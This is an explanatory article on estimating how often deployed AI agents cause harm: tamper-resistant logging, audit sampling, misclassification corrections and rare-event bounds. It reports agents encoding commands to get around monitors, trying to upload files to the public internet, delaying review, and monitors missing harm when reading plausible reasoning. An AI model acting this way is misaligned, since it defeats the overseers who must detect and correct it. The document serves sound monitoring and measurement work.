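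For this reason the operator also needs records from the systems that the agent acts on, such as the login service, the cloud platform or the code repository. TechRadar recommends treating the agent's account of itself as a claim to check against these records. For example, a transcript might list 12 web requests when the company's network gateway recorded 15. The reviewer can then check whether the other three were automatic retries or requests that the agent left out.

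However, the receiving system's log can't replace the transcript. It may show that A-31 logged in at 10:09, but not whether a manager had approved the login or a planted instruction had prompted it. The three US agencies' October practices therefore cover several layers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists these as the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), the host machine and the network. The co-founder of Mitiga who wrote the TechRadar article objects that the list omits identity, meaning the access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His firm sells security services, but his objection is serious for a company whose agents run on a vendor's machines, because it can read its own login records but can't inspect the vendor's host or harness.

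The agencies ask for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that agents can't access or interfere with. In practice, the harness should send each record to a separate machine as the action happens, using an account that the agent can't control. The storage on that machine should block changes and deletions for a fixed period.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change in the text gives a different fingerprint. The logging system calculates the fingerprint of each record from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

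hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone alters record 500 in a log of 10,000, the fingerprints of that record and the 9,500 after it no longer match. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the operator should save the latest one every hour where neither the agents nor the log's administrators can change it.

A hash chain doesn't reveal records that were false when the system wrote them or records the system never wrote. The operator can find missing records by numbering all records in sequence and having each source send a test entry every minute. The test entries make an interruption visible even when no agent is active. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, and want operators to check that logging works before restarting any agents.

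The operator should also keep the original records when software summarises them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the Logging Reference Architecture, a guide that CISA issued in August 2026. The guide treats the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. According to the guide, a log can be useless in an incident if the data arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. For example, a monitor's note that "the agent compared prices" might describe 37 of 38 tool calls accurately and omit the harmful one.

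### Coverage by type of activity

An overall coverage figure can conceal a gap in the activity where harm is most likely. Suppose the imagined operator records and monitors all its office work and programming but none of its evaluation runs, in which it tests new models before release:

| Activity | Runs | Events | Coverage | Events in the runs read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 700,000 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
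| Programming | 280,000 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Evaluation | 20,000 | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 98% | 300 |

Even if the monitor and reviewers make no mistakes, the operator finds 300 events in 980,000 runs. That is a rate of 0.031%, about 39% below the true 0.05%. The size of the error follows from two shares:

observed rate = true rate × (share of events covered / share of runs covered)

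Here that is 0.05% × (0.60 / 0.98). The observed rate is correct only if the two shares are equal, meaning that unread runs are as likely to contain an event as the runs the monitor reads. That assumption is doubtful for evaluation runs, which may involve unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The operator should publish coverage for each type of activity and shouldn't apply the rate from office work to evaluations.

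Missing helper calls cause a similar error in runs that appear fully covered. The imagined operator's runs average 40 actions. Suppose helpers carry out ten of these, the monitor covers only the other 30, and events are spread evenly over actions. The operator can then find at most 375 of its 500 events. If a new model delegates half its actions to helpers, the operator can find at most 250, and the observed rate falls by a third even though the agents do as much harm as before. An engineer comparing the two models would wrongly conclude that the new one is safer.

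A helper needs its own identifier, but its actions should count as part of the run that started it. Listing each helper separately in the register would inflate the number of runs and lower the rate per run.

These records depend on the operator knowing what activity exists. Rao and colleagues mention staff who have authorised AI tools at work but use personal accounts for some queries, so their employer can't see who is using which system. The operator can compare its register with the model provider's bill and the computing time on its own machines. If the register lists 1,000,000 runs and the provider charged for the equivalent of 1,030,000, the difference may come from longer tasks than usual or from unregistered runs. That check won't find personal accounts, because the bill goes to the employee. The October practices also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent should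 be able to reach them. Contact with one reveals an agent outside its boundary, even if the operator didn't know the agent was running.

### How long to keep the records

The US government now asks its agencies to keep logs for less time than it used to. A 2021 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set a baseline for priority logs of 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Its replacement, issued in May 2026, asks for six months of searchable data and 12 months of retrievable data. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes OMB's explanation that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The rules bind only federal agencies, and OMB wrote them for cybersecurity logs in general, but Mondaq expects private firms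 to use them as a reference point.

Harmful agent behaviour can take months to be detected, reported or confirmed. TechRadar gives three examples: a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. Six months of searchable logs would have covered all three, but might not have covered the January 2026 incident that Anthropic at first overlooked, because the company's disclosures began only in July.

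Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

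Many agents that write software or do office work will fall outside those categories. Even for systems inside them, Article 12 mostly states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, and gives no general list of fields to record for agents. A company could probably comply with it and still not know which agent had read another agent's file.

### What it costs to keep less

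Transcripts take up little storage. If each of the imagined operator's transcripts is half a megabyte, a month's runs fill 500 gigabytes and six months' fill three terabytes. Copies of the agents' working environments take up far more. At five gigabytes each, a million would fill five petabytes a month. Under the October practices, operators should preserve environments and model weights only as far as an investigation requires. Keeping the environments of the 10,395 flagged runs would take about 52 terabytes.

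An operator that wants to store fewer transcripts can sample them. It might keep the register line for every run, the full transcript of every flagged run, and the transcripts of a random 1% of the other 989,605 runs. That leaves about 20,300 transcripts out of a million. The register still supplies the denominator and the conditions, but the sample will contain only about one of the 100 events that the monitor missed. Sampling is even more likely to lose chains of events. If two unflagged runs are connected, the chance of keeping both transcripts is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The operator can raise that to 1% by sampling whole groups of connected runs, if the register recorded their reads and writes.

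Privacy creates a harder conflict, because a transcript contains whatever the agent read, including customers' emails and perhaps their medical details, and a reviewer looking for harmful behaviour sees all of it. The National Law Review advises companies to decide before an incident how to reconcile the agencies' evidence requirements with their own duties to minimise personal data. An operator can reduce the intrusion without destroying evidence by limiting who may open a transcript and logging each time someone does, but this slows review.

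Redaction removes names, account numbers and similar details before a reviewer sees the text. If the software deletes them, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether an agent sent a customer's address to that customer or to a stranger. Replacing each person's details with a consistent code, such as C-118 for one customer, lets the reviewer distinguish the two cases. But the codes don't guarantee anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite research on agent identifiers which found that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

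Aggregate reporting goes further and gives analysts only summaries of many conversations or runs. Anthropic's Clio works this way, and Anthropic describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity. An aggregate can show that refusals rose by 20% in a month, which may be all a manager needs, but nobody can use it to recount events under a new definition or to trace a stolen password. The operator could use aggregates for routine reporting and keep the underlying records in restricted storage for as long as an investigation might need them.

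A company that deploys another firm's model may not have the full records, because the vendor holds the trajectory if it hosts the agent. Rao and colleagues quote research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and they note that privacy commitments to business customers can prevent a provider from sharing its logs. Investigators inside a developer's offices can also have limited access. Charnock and colleagues report that the METR and Redwood Research staff who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

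The May 2026 workshop called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification. A deployer could ask its provider for the exact model version behind each call, advance notice of version changes, how long it keeps transcripts, and a deadline for handing them over after an incident. If a provider refuses to release the model's reasoning, the deployer can still count boundary crossings from its own gateway and login records, but it will often have to mark the agent's apparent belief as unknown.

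## Turning alerts into an estimated rate

Even with complete records, an operator can't have people read every run, so it has to estimate the number of events from the runs its monitor flags and a sample of the rest. The imagined operator has now made its monitor more selective. It flags 2,000 runs a month instead of 10,395, so staff can read every flagged run. The agents behave as before, so the month still contains 500 events.

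| Stage | Number in the month | What can go wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Activity | 1,000,000 runs | The register omits some runs |
| Monitor | 1,000,000 runs read | The monitor skips some runs or helper calls |
| Flag | 2,000 runs | The monitor misses events and flags harmless runs |
| Human review | 2,000 runs read | Reviewers misjudge some runs |
| Confirmed event | 300 | Several may belong to one cluster |
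| Estimate | about 500 events | The estimate of missed events rests on few cases |

### Auditing the unflagged runs

To get from 300 to 500, the operator needs an audit sample, which is a random selection of unflagged runs that reviewers read as carefully as the flagged ones. It draws 10,000 of its 998,000 unflagged runs, and the reviewers find an event in two of them. The same proportion in all the unflagged runs gives the number of missed events:

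(2 / 10,000) × 998,000 ≈ 200

The 300 confirmed events and the roughly 200 that the monitor missed make about 500 in a million runs, or 0.05%. The monitor caught 300 of the 500, so its sensitivity is 60%. It also flagged 1,700 of about 999,500 harmless runs, so its specificity is 99.83%.

The operator was lucky to get so close to the truth. Each event in the sample represents about 100 in the unflagged runs, so finding one event would have given an estimated total of about 400, and finding three would have given about 600. About one in seven such samples would contain no events. That result would give an upper bound on the number missed but wouldn't show that it was zero.

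The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of missed events. The lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain two or more events only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The limits are 0.0024% and 0.072%, or about 24 and 721 missed events. The month's total could be between 324 and 1,021, and the monitor's sensitivity between 29% and 93%.

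Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. Staff read every flag, so the count of 300 has no sampling error. Even if they had read only a random 500 of the flags and confirmed 75, the interval for events among the flagged runs would be about 240 to 370, a range of 130 compared with almost 700 for the missed events. Reading more flags would therefore barely improve the estimate. An audit sample of 100,000 runs with 20 events would narrow the interval for missed events to between 122 and 308, but at five minutes a transcript it would take more than 8,000 hours.

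A random sample is good for estimating a rate but poor at catching individual events. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. If the company sampled runs independently, it had about a 1.2% chance of reading at least one of the six runs involved.

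### Sampling suspicious runs more heavily

The operator can learn more from the same 10,000 readings if its monitor gives every run a suspicion score. Suppose that 190 of the 200 missed events are among the 50,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores. The operator reads 5,000 of those 50,000 runs and 5,000 of the other 948,000, and finds 19 events in the first group and none in the second.

It then has to weight the results, because suspicious runs were far more likely to be sampled. Each suspicious run that it read represents 10, and each ordinary run represents about 190. The estimate is 19 × 10 + 0 × 190, or 190 missed events. Without the weights, the estimate from 19 events in 10,000 runs would be about 1,900. If the score works this well, the standard error of the estimate falls from about 141 events to about 60.

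*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest that estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. The system is more likely to sample items with many views and high risk scores, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 for the same number of labels.

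The score decides only which items to examine, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the intervals became 63% wider and the bias stayed below 0.3%. However, every item must have some chance of selection, and the sampling should not favour high scores too strongly. In the same simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval about 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. The imagined operator has a milder version of this problem, since a single event among its 5,000 ordinary runs would have doubled the estimate.

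OpenAI takes a random sample for a related reason. Its monitoring begins with activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to an AI reviewer. Each event found in that sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. The 5% sample therefore measures only what the probes miss, and a separate audit is needed to measure what the AI reviewer misses.

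### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator may not be able to repeat the whole audit every month. Suppose that the monitor flags 1,850 runs in the next month and nobody has reviewed them yet. Either of the first month's rates may have changed, but if 15% of the flags are still real and the monitor still catches 60% of events, there were 1,850 × 0.15 / 0.60, or about 460, events.

But precision falls when events become rarer. If the true number of events has halved to 250, the monitor catches 150 of them and still flags about 1,700 harmless runs, for a total of about 1,850 flags. The shortcut's estimate then falls by only about 8%, even though harmful behaviour has fallen by half.

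A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 avoids this error by using sensitivity and specificity instead of precision:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by dividing the positive results into correct and false ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

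Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. For the second month, the result is (0.00185 + 0.9983 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.9983 − 1), or about 0.025%, which matches the correct count of 250 events. For the first month, the result is 0.05%, but that adds no information beyond the audit, because the operator calculated the sensitivity and specificity from the same data.

The correction is extremely sensitive to small errors in specificity when events are rare. These are the results for 2,000 flags if sensitivity is 60%:

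| Assumed specificity | False flags | Estimated events |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.79% | about 2,100 | below zero |
| 99.81% | about 1,900 | 167 |
| 99.83% | about 1,700 | 501 |
| 99.85% | about 1,500 | 835 |

Putting specificity at 99.81% instead of 99.83% cuts the estimate to a third. That difference of 0.02 percentage points adds 200 false flags in a million runs, and only 300 flags were real at the higher specificity. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If sensitivity were 50% instead of 60%, the estimate would rise from 501 to about 600.

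Some of these results are impossible. Staff confirmed 300 events in the first month, so 167 can't be right. A negative result means that the monitor flagged fewer runs than its assumed false-positive rate would produce even if there were no events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, set negative estimates to zero. An operator that did the same might report a month without harm only because its specificity figure was outdated. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result as a sign that the assumed values are wrong or don't fit the data.

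Their example shows how much the corrected estimate can depend on one validation result. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The researchers took the rapid test's specificity from a validation study that included 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that person had tested negative, the estimate would have been about 5.7%.

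The uncertainty in a corrected rate has three sources, and Edwards and colleagues give a formula that combines them. With f for the flagged share, p for the estimated rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + Se(1 − Se)p²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − p)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of runs in the month, m is the number of known events used to measure sensitivity, and r is the number of known harmless runs used to measure specificity. Suppose the imagined operator had measured its monitor on 50 events and 10,000 harmless runs:

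| Source of uncertainty | Standard error, in events |
|---|---:|
| The month's flags | 75 |
| Sensitivity, from 50 events | 58 |
| Specificity, from 10,000 harmless runs | 688 |
| All three together | 695 |

An estimate of 500 with a standard error of 695 is nearly useless. The operator would need about 650,000 harmless runs to know specificity to within 0.01 percentage points. An operator that reviews all its flags gets this precision with little extra work, since it can count the false flags among nearly a million harmless runs. A specificity figure from a vendor's test on a few hundred transcripts is far too imprecise.

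*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that reflect both the data under study and the data used to measure the judge. Adding and subtracting twice the standard error would give the imagined operator a range from about −890 to 1,890 events, even though a count can't be negative. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on this kind of normal approximation. One alternative is to resample both sets of data many times and see how much the estimate varies.

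For common problems the correction may hardly matter. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier marked 26.1% of skills as vulnerable, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%, because the number of vulnerable skills it missed was close to the number of safe skills it wrongly marked. The classifier's specificity was only 94.2%, and a monitor with that specificity would wrongly flag about 58,000 of the imagined operator's runs a month. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule the imagined operator needs the correction, because its false-positive rate is 85% of its flagged share.

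The correction also cannot produce a rate when the judge reports no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge of agents that handle transactions and estimated the judge's sensitivity to defect patterns at about 0.2. The judge reported no defects in one batch, so there was nothing to correct. Where it did report some, the corrected rate was only a rough guide, because sensitivity was measured per defect pattern and the rate per conversation turn. An operator makes the same mistake if it applies a sensitivity measured per action to a rate per run.

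### When the monitor's error rates change

Sensitivity and specificity also have to be accurate for the runs the operator applies them to. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model hold for another. If the monitor catches 60% of an old model's events but only 30% of a new one's, 300 confirmed events would imply 500 actual events for the old model and 1,000 for the new one.

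A monitor's sensitivity can also depend on what it reads. METR found that access to an agent's reasoning raised catch rates on average, but in some cases access can lower them. In an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, according to Diario TI, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to miss harmful actions.

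Precision measured on a test set also doesn't carry over to real traffic if the test set contains a larger share of bad cases. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, measured the precision and recall (another word for sensitivity) of AI judges on such a set, which is reasonable because sensitivity is hard to estimate from very few bad cases. The imagined operator's monitor would have a precision of 99.7% on a test set in which half the runs contain events, compared with 15% in its real traffic. Sensitivity measured on artificial cases holds only if they resemble real ones, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as external validity.

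### Errors by human and AI reviewers

The audit estimate assumes that reviewers are always right. If they wrongly saw an event in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, they would report about ten false events in the audit sample of 10,000, along with the two real ones. The estimate of missed events would then rise from 200 to about 1,200. A second reviewer could correct this by checking only the 12 runs reported as events.

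Checking the reported events does not reveal events that reviewers overlook. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the events they read, the flagged runs contain about 375 events rather than the 300 confirmed, and the audit's estimate will also be a fifth too low on average. To detect missed events, the operator can mix transcripts with known events into the reviewers' work without identifying them. It can also have other staff reread some of the runs that reviewers judged harmless.

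Reading 10,000 transcripts takes more than 800 hours at five minutes each, so many operators will use an AI reviewer for most of the audit. If it reads 100,000 unflagged runs and has the same error rates, it will report about 100 false events and 16 of the 20 real ones. People can check those 116 in about ten hours. They still need to read some of the runs the AI did not report to estimate how many events it missed.

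Dobi and colleagues compare their AI labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers before they use a new measure. Afterwards they keep sending a random part of the daily sample for human review. Because false positives dominate when violations are rare, the team checks a sudden rise by labelling the same items again and sending those that most affect the estimate to experts. An operator could run the same checks before telling managers that its agents have become more dangerous.

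Software can settle some cases without a reviewer. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within set boundaries under pressure to reach a goal, counts violations that software can verify and uses an AI judge for the remaining runs. For example, if software verifies violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the total is 28%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces the total to about 21%. *ScopeBench* reports the verified minimum and the uncorrected total as its main results, and includes the corrected figure, calculated with error rates from a pilot audit, only as a check.

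If an AI reviewer accepts the same false explanations from agents as the monitor does, the audit will find few missed events, and the operator will wrongly conclude that its monitor is highly sensitive. Having the reviewer judge some runs from the tool calls alone, without the agent's reasoning, would help reveal the problem.

### Runs that resemble each other

The intervals so far treat every run as independent. But runs that share a folder, a task or a faulty test environment tend to go wrong together, so a second run from the same group adds less information than a run from elsewhere. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of k runs it is:

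design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

The correlation ρ is 0 if runs in a group are no more alike than runs from different groups, and 1 if they always have the same result. When events are rare, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one run in a group contains an event, each of the others has about a 30% chance of containing one too.

Suppose the operator draws its audit sample as 1,000 groups of ten connected runs, which helps keep chains of events intact. If the correlation between runs in the same group is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones, and the interval becomes roughly 1.9 times as wide.

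With only two events, it is better to check where they occurred. If both were in the same group, the operator has found one affected group in 1,000. If every affected group contains two events, the interval for missed events is about 5 to 1,110 instead of 24 to 721.

For larger numbers of events, a common method is the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws whole groups at random from the data, allowing repeats, until it has as many groups as the original sample, and then recalculates the estimate. It repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which follows agents over a series of tasks, draws whole agents, while *ScopeBench* draws whole tasks.

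The right grouping depends on why the runs are alike. For example, Anthropic's four Opus 4.7 runs against one company shared a badly chosen target name. Grouping by agent would have treated those runs as separate evidence, but grouping by test environment would have kept them together. An operator unsure of the cause can calculate the interval for each plausible grouping and use the widest.

### Estimating from two detection channels

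An operator sometimes has a second source of reports, such as employees who notice that an agent has done something wrong. The overlap between the two sources gives another estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose the monitor found 300 events, staff reported 20, and 12 appear in both lists. The monitor therefore caught 12 of the 20 events that staff noticed, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is:

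(300 × 20) / 12 = 500

The two lists contain 308 different events, which leaves an estimated 192 that neither channel found. This method takes much less work than reading 10,000 transcripts, but an overlap of 12 out of 20 is a small sample, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the monitor's sensitivity is 36% to 81%, which corresponds to a total of about 370 to 830 events.

That interval assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch events that staff notice than other events, which is often false. Employees tend to notice deleted files and strange emails, which are also easy for a monitor to detect. Suppose all 20 staff reports concern such obvious events and the monitor catches 90% of them. The overlap is then 18, and the formula gives 333 events when the true number is still 500, even if neither channel makes a false report.

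Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the monitor is good at finding misuse of code repositories and staff mostly notice misdirected emails, the overlap might be only four, and the formula would give 1,500. Poor matching has the same effect, because an event listed under different run numbers is counted as two. Staff who report a case only after seeing the monitor's alert inflate the overlap, so the operator should record how each person learned of the case. With enough reports, the operator can estimate obvious and subtle events separately, but the estimates will still miss subtle events that staff never notice.

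### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on its monitoring of the coding agents used inside the company. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to each agent's full context, including reasoning and tool calls. Across tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. The agents' flagged behaviour included encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

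These figures put the rate of moderate alerts roughly between 0.001% and 0.01% of runs. The lower rate, one in 90,000, assumes 90 million runs, and the higher rate, one in 10,000, assumes 10 million. Both are well below the 0.2% of runs that the imagined operator's monitor flagged, but the two monitors have different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't show which agents behave better.

Converting the alert rate into an event rate requires knowing how many of the 1,000 alerts reviewers confirmed and how many events the monitor missed. If reviewers confirmed 15%, as in the imagined month, the alerts included 150 events; if they confirmed 90%, the alerts included 900. Missed events could change the estimate far more. Suppose there were 20 million runs and one in 10,000 of the unflagged ones contained an event. OpenAI's monitor would have missed about 2,000 events, and a random audit of 10,000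 unflagged runs would have had a better than one-in-three chance of finding none of them.

The monitor flagged every event that employees reported, which is mildly reassuring. The two-channel formula therefore gives an estimate of zero missed events, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. A monitor with a sensitivity of 60% would flag all of three reported cases about 22% of the time and all of five about 8% of the time, but would almost never flag all of 20. Even a long list of reports would mainly test the monitor on misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy employee to notice.

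The absence of alerts at the highest level has a similar limit. It is evidence against frequent, severe misbehaviour that the monitor can recognise. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that conceals its actions, because concealment could lower both the chance of an alert and the severity the monitor assigns.

Coverage is also uncertain. OpenAI put it at 99.9% in March, but METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's present monitoring system in July and August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also delay review indefinitely by not returning control to the user, and two client-controlled settings could switch the monitoring off. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. The findings concern later months, so they don't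 show that the March figure was wrong, but they do show why an operator should test its coverage instead of inferring it from the system's design.

OpenAI described a larger system in October. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring, along with red-teaming and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such an audit can supply the missing part of the March calculation if it includes a random sample of unflagged runs and its reviewers don't rely on the monitor's judgement.

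## Estimating rates before harm has been observed

An operator often has no events to count, either because a new model isn't in use yet or because the harm is so severe that the operator can't wait for the first case. Suppose the operator worries that an agent might delete a customer's database, and reviewers find no such deletion in 10,000 randomly chosen runs. The rate could still be above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

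If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, each run has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, and all n runs are clean with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a completely clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

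p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 events per million runs. In other words, the operator's agents could be deleting 300 databases a month, and a sample of this size would still have a one-in-twenty chance of containing none. A bound of one event per million requires about 3 million clean runs, which is three months of the operator's entire activity. (By the two-sided convention of the earlier Clopper-Pearson intervals, the 3 becomes 3.7.)

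The rule also helps an operator choose a sample size. If the true rate is about 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one event (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*).

A new kind of misbehaviour may go unnoticed if it occurs only once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for kinds OpenAI had not yet catalogued. They assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.0029%, or 20 expected occurrences in the sample, compared with 0.0004% under the rule of three.

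### Missed events and dependent runs

The bound is too low if the monitor or the reviewers miss events. If people check every flag correctly, the chance that a run produces a confirmed event is the monitor's sensitivity times the true rate, Se × p. The rule of three limits that product, so the bound on the true rate is:

p ≈ 3 / (n × Se)

At a sensitivity of 60%, 10,000 runs without a confirmed event give an upper bound of 500 per million runs, and lowering the bound to one per million requires 5 million such runs. The imagined operator's audit only narrowed the sensitivity to between 29% and 93%. At 29%, the upper bound from 10,000 runs is about 1,030 per million.

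Even that may be optimistic, because the operator measured the monitor's sensitivity on other kinds of events. Staff would have to stage some database deletions on a practice system to find out whether the monitor detects them. The same problem affects OpenAI's report of no highest-severity alerts in tens of millions of runs. Ten million runs without such an alert would give an upper bound of 0.3 events per million runs with a perfect monitor, but 3 per million if the monitor detected only one such event in ten.

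The rule also requires independent runs. With the correlated groups of ten described earlier, the bound for 10,000 runs rises from 300 to about 1,100 per million. Counting the 400,000 actions in those runs instead doesn't solve the problem, because the actions aren't independent either. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, points out that each step in an agent's work depends on the steps before it.

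An operator might also estimate a very low rate by multiplying two moderate ones. Suppose tests show that the agent tries to delete a database in at most one run in 1,000, and that a second model, which checks its commands, lets through at most one such attempt in 1,000. Multiplying these gives at most one deletion per million runs, and each figure requires only about 3,000 trials without a failure. This estimate holds only if the checker is no more likely to fail when the agent does. The position paper warns that a single fault may make several layers of a system fail together if they use the same underlying model. If every deletion attempt is caused by a misleading document that also fools the checker, the deletion rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

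### Small rates at large scale

The chance of at least one event in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With a one-in-a-million chance per run and a million runs, this comes to 63%. The imagined operator's figures for a month and a year would be:

| Chance per run | Expected events in a month | At least one in a month | At least one in a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 11% |
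| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 70% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

If each of N queries has probability p of producing an event, the expected number of events is N × p. When this number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one event, but the approximation fails as it approaches one. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation for a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an event, and gets a probability of 1 instead of 63%.

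The multiplication also magnifies differences in how an event is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures under three definitions: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus other failures to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish. It also finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures.

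*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once models are in use. Ordinary testing can't measure them in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, bounding an event's rate at one in a billion would take 3 billion runs in which it never occurs.

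### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test that produces no harmful answers can still provide information about how likely each query (input to the model) was to get one. Some queries may have had a 5% chance, and others a chance of one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They either sample many outputs for the same query or calculate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful sentence.

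Many queries that look safe in an ordinary test still have some probability of eliciting a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

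Jones and colleagues forecast what will happen with more queries in four steps:

1. They draw test queries from the same kind of use as they expect after release, and estimate each query's elicitation probability p.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line in the tail of many distributions.
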